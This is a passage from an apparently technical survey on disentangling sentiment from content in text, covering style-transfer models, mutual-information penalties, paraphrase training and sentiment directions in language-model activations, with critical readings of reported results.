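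The size of w also controls how far the sentence changes. As w rises, "really good service and food" first stays the same, then becomes "very good food but service is terrible!", then "bad service and food!" and finally "very terrible service and food!". The intermediate version reverses the verdict on the service but keeps the praise for the food, so it isn't a milder opinion of both. On Yelp, 95.4% of outputs had the intended sentiment, and BLEU against human rewrites was 24.6. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the edit sometimes fails by merely adding phrases that match the target, and one of their outputs contains "very good delicious either".

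Such an edit can also move the code into a region where the decoder has had no training, as happened in Xu and colleagues' experiments. *Revision in Continuous Space* (2019) uses a variational autoencoder to reduce that risk. It adds a second predictor, which predicts from the code which words the decoded sentence will contain. Each step follows two gradients, one towards the target sentiment and one towards keeping chosen words, such as the original nouns. After the joint training, Liu, Fu and colleagues retrain both predictors on sentences decoded from random codes, so the predictors learn what the decoder will write. This makes it harder for an edit to change the predicted sentiment without changing the text.

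Seven judges rated the outputs from 1 to 5 for sentiment, content and fluency, and a rewrite succeeded if it scored at least 3 on all three. On Yelp, 72% of Liu and colleagues' rewrites succeeded in their balanced setting, against 54% for the delete-and-retrieve system, 22% for cross-alignment and 78% for rewrites by people. Their best rate on Amazon was 50%, against 60% for people. Some content still changes by accident. For example, the balanced version changed a review about sitting down and getting slow and lazy service into one where "we sat down the street" and the service was fast.

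### Rewriting by prompt

Large language models can rewrite a review from a written instruction, called a prompt, without being trained for the task. In *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024) found that some prompted models changed sentiment and removed offensive language well in English but only moderately well in Hindi and Bengali. They also found that further training on examples improved the results.

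Larger models do much better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to classify film reviews, edit each review as little as possible to change the verdict, and then classify the edited version. The next table gives the results for four sizes of Qwen-2.5, a family of models with downloadable weights, under the simplest prompt. Similarity compares numerical summaries of the original and edited reviews and has a maximum of 1. The last column is the share of edits that fell on passages people had marked as evidence for the original verdict.

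| Parameters | Verdict changed | Similarity to original | Edits on marked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 16.6% | 0.860 | 28.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.8% | 0.925 | 33.1% |
| 32 billion | 92.0% | 0.944 | 42.5% |
| 72 billion | 94.0% | 0.965 | 54.3% |

The largest model's edits almost always flip its own sentiment classification while leaving most of the review unchanged. But nearly half of those edits fall outside the evidence that annotators marked. Some of these may change opinions the annotators didn't mark, and others may change content. The score doesn't distinguish between the two. Qwen-2.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so these rates probably understate what prompting can now achieve.

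Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that makes the model list the words responsible for the verdict before changing any, which is a rough way of separating sentiment from content in the text itself. In their example, the simple prompt turns a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" into one that was "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", dropping the mention of the audience. When the model lists the words first, the ending becomes "managed to engage the audience". Listing the words usually made the edits smaller and placed more of them on marked evidence, but it did not consistently change more verdicts. For the largest Qwen model, the share of verdicts changed fell from 94.0% to 82.9%.

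Repeated attempts can raise the success rate further. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had a language model edit film reviews and a separate classifier judge the results. They returned each failure to the language model with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that most influenced it. A single direct prompt changed the classifier's verdict for 59% to 92% of reviews, depending on the model. With feedback, the rate was at least 96% for every model and every kind of feedback, and similarity to the original was between 0.80 and 0.90. Because the process stops as soon as the classifier changes its verdict, some of the successes may be mistakes by the classifier.

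Prompting is weaker when the request is for a precise degree of sentiment. Gu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity*, asked for Yelp reviews at each of five star levels. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, did worse when prompted than a model they had trained on filtered GPT-4o-mini rewrites and then rewarded for reaching the requested level. They call prompting a "non-disentangled" method and suggest that it can't regulate small differences in intensity because it mixes style with content. But they describe their own method as non-disentangled too, so their result supports training for the task and gives no evidence that finer control requires representing sentiment separately from content. The rewards also came partly from a star-rating classifier, which may give their model an advantage on similar measures.

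These results show that a model can produce good rewrites without being forced to separate sentiment from content. They don't show whether a large model separates the two internally, because the researchers examined only its outputs.

Scoring the rewrites does require separating sentiment from content. A sample prompt for rating content preservation in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) instructs the rater to "ignore any differences in sentiment", so the rater has to decide which differences those are. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites work by Pauli and colleagues, who found that automatic measures of content preservation are also affected by the change of style, which can lead to false conclusions about which measures work. A rewrite that turns "slow service" into "fast service" may lose points for making the requested change.

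### What a separated code could still offer

A decoder can learn to ignore sentiment that leaks into the content code, but other programs that read the code, such as the hiring system in the first section, may not. If a search program uses this code to find reviews similar to a complaint about a dessert, it may return complaints about parking ahead of praise for the same dessert.

Separation would also help researchers measure how writing style affects readers. Suppose a booking site wants to know whether formal reviews attract more customers than casual ones. Comparing existing reviews won't answer this, because people who write formally may also visit different restaurants and order different dishes. With separate codes for content and formality, researchers could change the formality of a review, keep its content fixed, and compare how readers respond to the two versions.

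*Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) tests this idea on generated one-sentence reviews of Asian restaurants, and counts sentiment as part of the content to preserve. The model rewrote each of ten reviews in 100 target styles. On average, the rewrites approximately kept the restaurant, dish, taste and sentiment. Praise generally remained praise, but the strength of the sentiment could change, a few cases changed more seriously, and some rewrites contained errors of grammar or meaning. Such errors largely cancel out over many reviews if they are unrelated to formality, but if formal rewrites tend to be milder, the site would mistake an effect of weaker praise for an effect of formality.

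## Do mutual-information penalties and paired sentences separate more cleanly?

Searching by one aspect and keeping a protected attribute out of a decision both need codes that hold only the information they should, and adversarial training doesn't reliably produce them. Researchers have tried replacing the adversary either with a penalty on the estimated mutual information between the codes or with training on pairs of sentences that share their content, from which the model can learn what should stay the same. Mutual-information penalties did better than an adversary in one study and worse in another. Training on pairs removes the attribute from the content code but leaves a good deal of content in the attribute code.

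### An objective built from mutual information

In *Improving Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Cheng, Min and colleagues encode each sentence x as an attribute code s of 32 numbers and a content code c of 512 numbers. They train the encoder to lower

I(s; c) − I(c; x) − I(s; y)

where y is the sentiment label. The first term is the overlap between the codes. The other two reward the content code for describing the sentence and the attribute code for revealing the label.

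They derive the objective from the variation of information, a distance between two random variables:

VI(a; b) = H(a) + H(b) − 2 I(a; b)

Here H is the entropy, and the distance is zero when each variable determines the other. Like any distance, it obeys the triangle inequality, so VI(s; x) + VI(x; c) is at least VI(s; c). Substituting the definition, the gap between the two sides is

2 H(x) + 2 [ I(s; c) − I(x; c) − I(x; s) ]

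H(x) depends only on the data, so closing the gap means lowering the bracket. But the bracket treats s and c alike, so lowering it does not determine which code holds the sentiment. Cheng and colleagues therefore replace I(x; s) with I(s; y). The attribute code s depends on the label y only through the sentence x, so I(s; y) is never larger than I(x; s), and the new expression is an upper bound on the old one.

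The gap can be zero even when the sentence's information does not split into two independent codes, contrary to their claim. If both codes are complete copies of the sentence, all three distances are zero and so is the gap. For an encoder without randomness, the gap measures only how much of the sentence the two codes together fail to record.

Using the label fixes part of this problem. The table shows the final objective computed on the four equally common reviews from the first section, which carry one bit of topic and one bit of sentiment. Lower values are better.

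| Attribute code holds | Content code holds | I(s; c) | I(c; x) | I(s; y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Topic | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Sentiment | Topic and sentiment | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Topic and sentiment | Topic | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Topic and sentiment | Topic and sentiment | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The objective penalises topic in the attribute code, but a full copy of the sentiment in the content code adds no net penalty. The copy adds one bit of overlap between the codes, which the objective penalises, and one bit of information about the sentence to the content code, which it rewards equally. Only the way the terms are estimated, or the variational autoencoder's loss, which Cheng and colleagues add to the objective, could discourage the copy.

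### Estimating the overlap

To raise I(c; x), Cheng and colleagues train a second decoder to reproduce the sentence from the content code alone. That decoder can't determine whether to output "delicious" or "disgusting" unless the content code contains the sentiment, so this loss favors putting sentiment in the content code. To raise I(s; y), they train a classifier on the attribute code.

For the overlap they prove an upper bound. Over M sentences, it is the average of

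Rⱼ = log p(sⱼ | cⱼ) − (1/M) Σₖ log p(sⱼ | cₖ)

The first term measures how well a sentence's own content code predicts its attribute code, and the second measures how well the content codes of all M sentences predict that same attribute code on average. If the content code carries no information about the attribute code, the two terms are equal.

The bound overestimates the overlap, which is useful. Suppose the attribute code is just the sentiment, with both values equally common, and the content code predicts it correctly 90% of the time. The true mutual information is 0.37 nats. The average log-probability is −0.33 with a sentence's own content code and −1.20 with a random one, so the bound is about 0.88. Leaking sentiment into the content code therefore raises the penalty by 0.88 but raises I(c; x) by only 0.37, so the encoder does better without the leak.

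This argument needs the true distribution p(s | c), which nobody knows. Cheng and colleagues train a network to approximate it, and each round of training goes through four steps:

1. The encoder turns a batch of 128 sentences into pairs of codes.
2. The network learns to predict each attribute code from its own content code.
3. For each sentence, the program picks a random content code from the batch and computes how much worse the network predicts with that one.
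4. The encoder changes to shrink this difference, along with the other losses.

With a learned network, the estimate may no longer be an upper bound. A network that makes the same prediction for every content code gives an estimate of zero, however much information the codes share. If the network has learned the nine-in-ten rule and the encoder then reverses it, the estimate drops from 0.88 to −0.88 while the true mutual information stays at 0.37. Adversarial training, which also alternates between updating a predictor and an encoder, can fail in the same way.

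Zero overlap may not be the right target. In the earlier example where customers praise food more often than service, a perfect topic code and a perfect sentiment code share 0.12 bits, so a penalty on I(s; c) would penalize even perfect codes.

### What the penalty achieved

Cheng and colleagues test the separation by comparing the content codes of positive and negative Yelp sentences. One of their measures, the energy distance, is zero when the two groups have the same distribution. It is 0.015 for the full model, 0.077 without the overlap penalty, and 0.048 for the model of John and colleagues. However, they did not train a probe, and in 512 dimensions a small distance is weak evidence that the sentiment is gone. Suppose one number in the code is +1 for praise and −1 for complaints, and the other 511 are random draws from a standard normal distribution. With the cosine distances that Cheng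 and colleagues use, the energy distance would be about 0.008, even though the first number gives the sentiment exactly.

The rewriting results are more informative. In this test the model combines the content code of one sentence with the attribute code of another.

| Model | Intended sentiment | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 52.1% | 20.8 |
| With I(s; y) | 86.1% | 16.4 |
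| With I(c; x) | 50.2% | 36.3 |
| With both | 79.1% | 27.5 |
| With both and the overlap penalty | 85.7% | 35.2 |
| John and colleagues' model | 85.0% | 34.9 |
| Back-translation | 86.3% | 35.6 |

Adding I(c; x) to a model that already has I(s; y) lowers the success rate from 86.1% to 79.1%, as one would expect if the new term draws sentiment into the content code. The overlap penalty recovers nearly all of the loss and also preserves more of the original wording. But the finished model is less than a point better than the adversarial one on either measure, and slightly worse than back-translation, which isn't designed to separate sentiment from content.

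The attribute code also seems to carry more than a sentiment label. Given the content of "I am so disappointed with palm today" and the attribute code of "we were both so impressed", the model generated "I am so impressed with palm again". With the same content and the attribute code of a sentence about fantastic food, it generated "I am good with palm today".

### Correcting for the adversary's mistakes

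Colombo, Clavel and Piantanida (2021), in *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations*, start from what an adversary's loss measures. For a code c and a label y,

I(c; y) = H(y) − CE + KL

where CE is the adversary's average loss (the cross-entropy) and KL is the divergence between the true label probabilities and the ones the adversary gives. An encoder can raise CE by removing the attribute, which lowers the mutual information, or by making the adversary wrong, which raises KL by the same amount and leaves the mutual information alone. Adversarial training ignores KL. It pushes down H(y) − CE, which is a lower bound on the mutual information, and a low value of a lower bound is no guarantee of anything.

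The sign-swapping encoder from the previous section shows the size of the error. Suppose the adversary still follows the old rule after a swap and gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9. Its loss is then 2.30 nats, so H(y) − CE is 0.69 − 2.30 = −1.61 nats. The KL term is also 2.30 nats, and adding it back gives 0.69 nats, the full bit of sentiment that the code contains.

To estimate KL, Colombo and colleagues train another network, a critic, to distinguish real pairs of codes and labels from pairs whose label comes from the classifier's own predictions. If the classifier is right, the two kinds of pair look the same and the correction is zero. In a second version, they replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which has a parameter α. When α is above 1, this divergence is at least as large as KL, so the result is still an upper bound. They acknowledge that the guarantee may fail when a trained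 critic supplies the correction, so they call the estimates "surrogates". Their method still alternates between training these networks and training the encoder, so it differs less from adversarial training than they suggest.

The corrected estimates do work better in their tests, which use a newly trained probe. On Elazar and Goldberg's tweets, both versions reduced the probe for race to chance accuracy, while accuracy on the main task dropped by 5%. The bound that Cheng and colleagues use, applied here to the code and the label, produced only two outcomes. Either the probe stayed near 60% and the main task hardly suffered, or the probe fell to about 50% and few useful features were left. On restaurant reviews with five categories, the adversarial model failed even at a weight of 0.01, while the corrected estimates gave usable results over a range of weights.

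Colombo and colleagues also found that, on Yelp sentences, increasing the weight on the penalty made it easier for the decoder to change the sentiment but caused it to keep less of the content. At a high weight, both the adversary and the uncorrected bound turned a sentence about freshly made, flavorful food into a variant of "i hate it". The Rényi version with α = 1.3 produced "it was a little overpriced and not very good", which is a more specific complaint but brings in price, which the original sentence was not about.

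People rated 100 rewritten sentences from each system.

| System | Intended sentiment | Content (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 63% | 2.4 |
| Uncorrected bound | 65% | 2.6 |
| KL correction | 63% | 2.6 |
| Rényi, α = 1.5 | 70% | 2.9 |
| Rényi, α = 1.8 | 58% | 3.0 |
| Rewrites by people | 78% | 3.4 |

The ranking depends on α. The three raters also barely agreed about content (0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the differences in that column are weak evidence.

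### An adversary against a penalty

Sentiment may be hard to separate from content because so many content words express it. Negation and uncertainty look easier. In "Trees might not have leaves", "not" expresses the negation and "might" the uncertainty, and linguistic theory treats both as independent of the statement they modify. In *Learning Disentangled Representations of Negation and Uncertainty*, Vasilakes, Zerva and colleagues (2022) gave each attribute a single number in the code of a variational autoencoder and left 62 numbers for the content. They trained it on about 14,000 hand-labelled review sentences and 100,000 Amazon sentences that a simple classifier had labelled from 20 cue words for each attribute.

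They did not train the content code to predict the sentence's words, because such a loss would reward it for storing "not" and "might". The I(c; x) term has the same flaw. They then added losses in different combinations, including the bound Cheng and colleagues used, and trained linear probes on the content code. The last column shows the estimated mutual information between the content code and negation, apparently in nats.

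| Losses | F1 for negation | F1 for uncertainty | Information about negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder only | 0.695 | 0.665 | 0.297 |
| Labels | 0.684 | 0.649 | 0.222 |
| Labels and adversary | 0.550 | 0.538 | 0.166 |
| Labels and overlap penalty | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.182 |
| All of these | 0.557 | 0.551 | 0.147 |

Labels alone were enough for the two single-number codes to capture negation (F1 0.961) and uncertainty (F1 0.952), but they removed little of that information from the content code. The adversary lowered the probe's score much further than the overlap penalty did, although part of that difference may arise because the adversary and the probe are both linear classifiers. The two methods have similar mutual-information estimates.

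Vasilakes and colleagues describe the content code's final scores as near-random, but the estimate in the last column suggests that the code still contains some information about negation. About 20% of the test sentences contain a negation, so the uncertainty about whether a sentence has one is 0.51 nats before the code is known, and 0.147 nats would be 29% of that. Estimates for codes with 62 dimensions are rough, but a linear probe may well have missed some of this information.

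Separating the codes cleanly did not give reliable control over the output. When the researchers flipped the negation number in the full model, it successfully removed a negation 87% of the time but added one only 38% of the time. For uncertainty, the figures were 86% and 36%. They traced this to sentence length. The content code accounted for 90% of the variation in the number of words, so the decoder had no room for an extra "not". When it removed one, it sometimes filled the gap by repeating a word, as in "but it does fit fit the net galaxy s". A probe for negation would not have revealed this problem, because nobody had labelled sentence length.

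### Encoding the rewritten sentence again

In *Text Attribute Control via Closed-Loop Disentanglement*, Sha and Lukasiewicz add a training check on the decoder's output, which penalties on the codes don't cover. The model encodes a sentence, replaces its attribute code with one drawn from the distribution for the opposite sentiment, generates a new sentence, and encodes that sentence. The new attribute code should match the replacement, and the new content code should match the original.

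They enforce this with contrastive losses, which ask the encoder to pick the right match out of several candidates. If c is the original content code and c̃ is the content code of the rewritten sentence, the loss is

−log [ exp(c̃·c / τ) / Σᵢ exp(c̃·cᵢ / τ) ]

where the sum runs over the content codes of all the sentences in the batch and τ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The product c̃·c is large when the two codes are similar. Simply minimising the distance between c and c̃ would be easier, but the encoder could do that by giving every sentence nearly the same content code. The contrastive loss prevents this because c̃ has to resemble c more than it resembles the others.

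The table shows Yelp results for the variational versions. Overlap is the BLEU score against the original sentence with sentiment words removed. Each of the three "Without" rows removes more than the row above it.

| Version | Intended sentiment | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| John and colleagues' model | 93.4% | 17.9 |
| Earlier mutual-information method | 94.4% | 21.2 |
| Closed loop | 95.1% | 22.5 |
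| Closed loop, squared distance for content | 94.5% | 15.6 |
| Without the content losses | 95.9% | 13.6 |
| Without the loss on the rewritten attribute code | 92.8% | 12.8 |
| Without the loss on the copied attribute code | 88.7% | 12.4 |

Sha and Lukasiewicz also developed the earlier mutual-information method, and their closed loop improves on it only slightly. The closed loop is faster, taking about 22 minutes for one pass through the Yelp data, while the other two methods take about 44. Of its added losses, those on content do the most to preserve the wording. Removing them lowers the overlap from 22.5 to 13.6.

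It is less clear whether the content code is free of sentiment. Sha and Lukasiewicz show scatter plots in which the content codes of positive and negative sentences mix, and they report a version of the mutual information gap that subtracts the content code's information about sentiment from the attribute code's, but they did not report a probe. The contrastive loss only requires a rewritten sentence to be recognisable among the others in its batch. A review of a particular pizza is easy to recognise by its subject, so its content code could keep some sentiment without raising the loss much.

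### One loss at a time

These studies differ in data, model size and tests, so comparing their results can't show which method separates best. Vishnubhotla and colleagues kept all three fixed and changed only the losses. They used an autoencoder with two codes of 16 numbers each and trained it on the restaurant descriptions in PersonageNLG.

Their supervised losses come in the same two kinds as those of John and colleagues: helping losses, which train each code to predict its own aspect (here the personality type or the facts), and adversarial losses. Their paraphrase losses use pairs of descriptions that state the same facts in different styles. The model swaps the two content codes, keeps each attribute code in place, and must still reproduce both descriptions:

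−log p(x₁ | a₁, c₂) − log p(x₂ | a₂, c₁)

Here a₁ and c₁ are the attribute and content codes of the first description. Any style information in c₂ comes from the wrong sentence, so the decoder learns to take the style from a₁. Another loss keeps the content codes of paraphrases closer together than those of random pairs.

The first two numeric columns in the table below give probe scores for leakage, where lower is better. The next two measure how much a sentence overlaps with its nearest neighbour, in stylistic wording for attribute codes and in facts for content codes. The last two compare a rewritten description with its target.

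| Losses | Style read from content code | Facts read from attribute code | Nearest attribute code | Nearest content code | Rewriting: style | Rewriting: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Both kinds, style only | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Helping losses only, style and facts | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
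| Both kinds, style and facts | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Paraphrases | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Paraphrases, both kinds for style | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Fixed vector per personality | 0.31 | – | – | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Adversaries help in the content code, where they lower the probe's score from 0.65 to 0.23. They have no measurable effect in the attribute code, where the score is 0.59 without them and 0.60 with them, and no combination of losses lowers it below 0.59.

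The paraphrase losses remove personality information from the content code almost as well, without using any personality labels, and a probe can then predict personality from the attribute code with a score of 0.95. The losses don't remove content from the attribute code nearly as well, and the formula suggests why. When the model reconstructs x₁, the attribute code a₁ comes from x₁ itself, so any facts copied into a₁ are correct and help the decoder. Training would need a second kind of pair, with the same style but different facts, for those copied facts to hurt reconstruction.

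The retrieval scores suggest that the content code still carries style, even though a probe detects almost none in it. In the model with all the supervised losses, the sentence with the nearest content code shares 85% of the original's stylistic wording, down from 95% in the plain autoencoder. The sentence with the nearest attribute code shares only 70%. Descriptions with the same facts probably share some connecting words too, which would inflate the 85% figure, but the content code is still a better guide to stylistic wording than the attribute code, which is meant to hold it.

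All the methods rewrite sentences poorly. Training with the full set of supervised losses works best, beating the fixed vector on both style and facts, so a code taken from the individual sentence is useful. But in one output, a child-friendly Italian pub in the riverside area becomes a coffee shop in the city centre that isn't child-friendly.

On human-written text, Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared only the plain autoencoder with the combination of paraphrases and style labels. They used the eight Bible translations and GYAFC, a set of 120,000 pairs of formal and informal sentences.

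| Data and model | Style read from content code | Paraphrases among five nearest | Rewriting: style | Rewriting: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GYAFC, plain | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| GYAFC, paraphrases and labels | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 3.6 |
| Bible, plain | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 1.3 |
| Bible, paraphrases and labels | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 3.4 |

Retrieval improves a great deal on both datasets, so the codes are useful for finding paraphrases. They are nearly useless for writing paraphrases, since a BLEU score below 4 out of 100 means that the rewritten sentences share almost no word sequences with their targets. We can learn little from the first column for GYAFC, because the probe did no better than guessing between two styles even before the extra losses were added.

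### What the pairs have to contain

Paraphrases suit formality and translation style because people can say the same thing formally or informally. Praise and complaints about the same meal mean different things, so whoever collects sentiment pairs has to decide which differences count as content.

Pairs chosen for one purpose can also fail to remove unwanted information. Researchers have used contrastive learning to train style embeddings, which are meant to represent how a text is written regardless of its subject. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang tested two published sets of these embeddings on simple sentences that praised or criticised a food or a drink. Sentiment counts as style in both sets, and probes identified it with 100% accuracy. But probes also distinguished food from drink with 97% accuracy on one set and 96% on the other, compared with 50%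 for guessing.

Wibisono and Wang's own method trains both codes on pairs of texts that share content and pairs that share style. One loss favors similar content codes for texts with the same content, a second does the same for style, and a third requires the two codes together to reconstruct the original. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, the separation is perfect if all three losses reach zero, but concede that training won't get there. The method worked in their controlled examples, but a representation of news headlines failed because its style supervision was too narrow.

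Wibisono and Wang also offer a fourth loss, which is less strict than a mutual-information penalty. It encourages every content to be able to occur with every style, but doesn't require all combinations to be equally common. Food reviews may be positive more often than service reviews, as long as some food reviews are negative and some service reviews are positive. They note that separating sentiment from content would be difficult or impossible if every positive review were about food and every negative one about drinks.

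## Do large language models hold sentiment along its own direction, and can it be erased?

Researchers designed the models in the previous sections to separate sentiment from content. Large language models learn mainly to predict the next word, but when prompted, they can reverse a review's sentiment while keeping most of its other content. Researchers have found a direction in the activations of such models that accounts for much of how the models classify sentiment. Erasing this direction prevents simple probes from detecting sentiment, but more flexible probes can often still recover an erased attribute.

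### Directions in activation space

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Nobody has divided those numbers into a content code and an attribute code.

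According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent many properties of a text as directions in activation space. If d is a vector of length 1 that points in the sentiment direction, the sentiment in an activation h is the dot product h·d. This direction can involve all 4,096 numbers in h. The single sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found in 2017 is the special case in which only one entry of d is not zero. If d is at right angles to the directions for all other properties, moving h along d changes the sentiment without changing those properties. The representation is then disentangled even if no single number stands for sentiment.

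The simplest way to find such a direction is to average the activations of positive texts, average those of negative texts, and subtract:

d ∝ mean(h | positive) − mean(h | negative)

The subtraction cancels anything equally common in both groups but keeps everything else. In the earlier example, food is the subject of two thirds of the positive reviews but a quarter of the negative ones, so the result is the sentiment direction plus 5/12 of the difference between food and service. To avoid this, researchers often use texts that differ only in sentiment.

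### One direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) made the first detailed study of whether language models hold sentiment along its own direction. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models, on film reviews generated from a template. In each review, somebody calls a film incredible and enjoys it, for example, or calls it horrible and hates it. The model then has to complete the sentence "This movie is".

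They looked for the direction in five ways. Besides subtracting the means, they trained a logistic regression probe, split the activations into two clusters without using labels, and took the direction in which the activations varied most. The fifth method, distributed alignment search, finds the direction that changes the model's output most when its value is swapped between two texts. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, the cosine similarity between any two of the directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Similarity to a random direction was at most 0.02. All five methods used the same adjectives, so some agreement was likely, but the directions also worked on other text. In "Don't doubt it", for instance, "doubt" starts out negative and becomes positive in later layers. Across 27 examples with negation, between 78% and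 100% of such words changed sign, depending on the direction.

A direction that works well for reading sentiment does not necessarily work well for changing it. To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues ran the model on pairs of texts with opposite sentiments and replaced only the value of h·d in one text with the value from the other. When d was the mean difference, the swap reversed Pythia's sentiment prediction on 82% of the template reviews but on only 17% of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. When distributed alignment search found d, the figures rose to 100% and 53.5%, although the researchers warn that this method can overfit or push activations into ranges that the model does not normally produce.

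They also removed the sentiment direction from every token and layer of a larger Pythia model while it classified treebank sentences as positive or negative. They used only sentences with a comma that the model had already classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction lowered it to 62%, or 76% of the way to the 50% expected from guessing. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

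Removing the direction at the commas alone caused an 18-point drop, nearly half of the total loss. Commas express no opinion, so the sentiment there must have come from the preceding words. In another test, the prompt described one person who loves parties and another who hates them, and the model predicted how one of them would feel about an invitation. Swapping the activations on the commas affected the prediction about as much as swapping those on the phrases about parties. The punctuation became more important as the researchers inserted more irrelevant text after the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens, swapping the activations on the full stops had 15% more effect than swapping those on the phrases.

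These experiments show that the models use the direction to judge sentiment, but they do not measure what else the direction affects. The remaining 62% accuracy suggests that the models hold some information about sentiment outside the direction. Tigges and colleagues suspect that the direction combines several more specific kinds of sentiment.

### What a shared direction leaves out

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the difference between a positive and a negative text lies along one direction. They had GPT-4o outline everyday events, each with a good and a bad outcome, and kept 221. GPT-4o then wrote both outcomes of each event in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers). These eight usages gave 221 × 8 × 2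 = 3,536 texts. In one event, a restaurant changes its reservation times. The casual complaint mentions "a confusing message", while the version for children says that the staff "didn't tell everyone well".

Du and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They represented each text by either the average of its token vectors or its last token vector. For each event and usage, they subtracted the negative text's activations from the positive text's. They averaged these differences over 155 events to get a shared sentiment direction, and tested it on 33 other events.

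In the table, alignment is the cosine between the shared direction and the average difference for the four tones. The next two columns describe individual differences. A simple classifier then tried to identify the tone or audience from what remained, and the last two columns show how much better it did than in nearly all trials with shuffled labels. All figures are medians or other summaries across layers.

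| Model and vector | Alignment of average | Share of squared length | Length remaining | Tone margin | Audience margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, average | 0.962 | 18.8% | 89.9% | 17.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Mistral, average | 0.965 | 18.0% | 90.4% | 22.0 points | 20.1 points |
| Gemma, average | 0.968 | 17.2% | 90.9% | 11.4 points | 14.4 points |
| Llama, last token | 0.957 | 24.4% | 86.8% | 32.6 points | 32.6 points |
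| Mistral, last token | 0.953 | 19.2% | 89.8% | 35.2 points | 28.4 points |
| Gemma, last token | 0.975 | 30.1% | 83.3% | 35.6 points | 28.0 points |

Including the audience averages, alignment was between 0.953 and 0.975, yet the shared direction held only 17% to 30% of the squared length of an individual difference. These results are compatible because averaging mostly cancels whatever varies from event to event. Suppose the shared part is 20% of each difference's squared length and the other 80% points in an unrelated direction for each event. A single difference then has a cosine of √0.2 = 0.45 with the shared direction. In the average of 33 such differences, the shared part stays at 0.2, while the rest shrinks to about 0.8 / 33 = 0.024. The cosine rises to √(0.2 / 0.224) = 0.94, close to what Du and colleagues observed.

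The share removed is also consistent with the remaining length, since removing 19% of the squared length leaves 81%, and the square root of 0.81 is 0.90.

A classifier can identify tone and audience from the remainder, so part of it depends on them. It also contains every other difference between the two texts. For example, a clear announcement and a confusing one differ in what happened as well as in whether it was good. The 70% to 83% of squared length outside the shared direction is therefore a mixture of usage, event details and perhaps more specific kinds of sentiment, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

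Du and colleagues next summarised the part that varied with tone in three dimensions and the part that varied with audience in another three. They erased one set at a time from the test differences, then averaged three measures of how clearly the differences still reflected usage. Depending on the model, this average fell to 46–54% of its original level for tone and 54–64% for audience. Erasing three random dimensions had almost no effect. The tone and audience dimensions are at right angles to the shared sentiment direction by construction, so erasing them could not have changed the sentiment along it.

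In the final test, the researchers steered Llama by changing its activations while it generated text. Each prompt gave an event, an outcome and a tone. The researchers added the direction for a different tone, after removing any part that lay along the shared sentiment direction. GPT-4o compared each steered sentence with four controls, including unsteered output and output steered in a random direction, and judged the steered sentence closer to the target tone in 564 of 608 comparisons (92.8%). On the same sentences, Claude Sonnet 5 picked the steered one 93.6% of the time. Of the 152 steered sentences, 150 (98.7%) kept the requested outcome.

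This is good evidence that tone has directions of its own. It is weaker evidence that sentiment is separate from tone, because the prompt still stated the outcome while the model wrote. The model could have taken the sentiment from the prompt even if steering the tone had disturbed its own representation of sentiment. The experiment also didn't test whether changing sentiment would preserve tone.

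### Emotions within sentiment

Some of the structure around the sentiment direction may come from particular emotions. Sofroniew and others had earlier found that emotion-related directions influence the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) examined how such directions relate to sentiment in two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. They used labelled texts to find a direction for each of eight emotions: joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. Each emotion's direction is its mean activation minus the average of the other seven emotions' means. The eight directions add up to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions.

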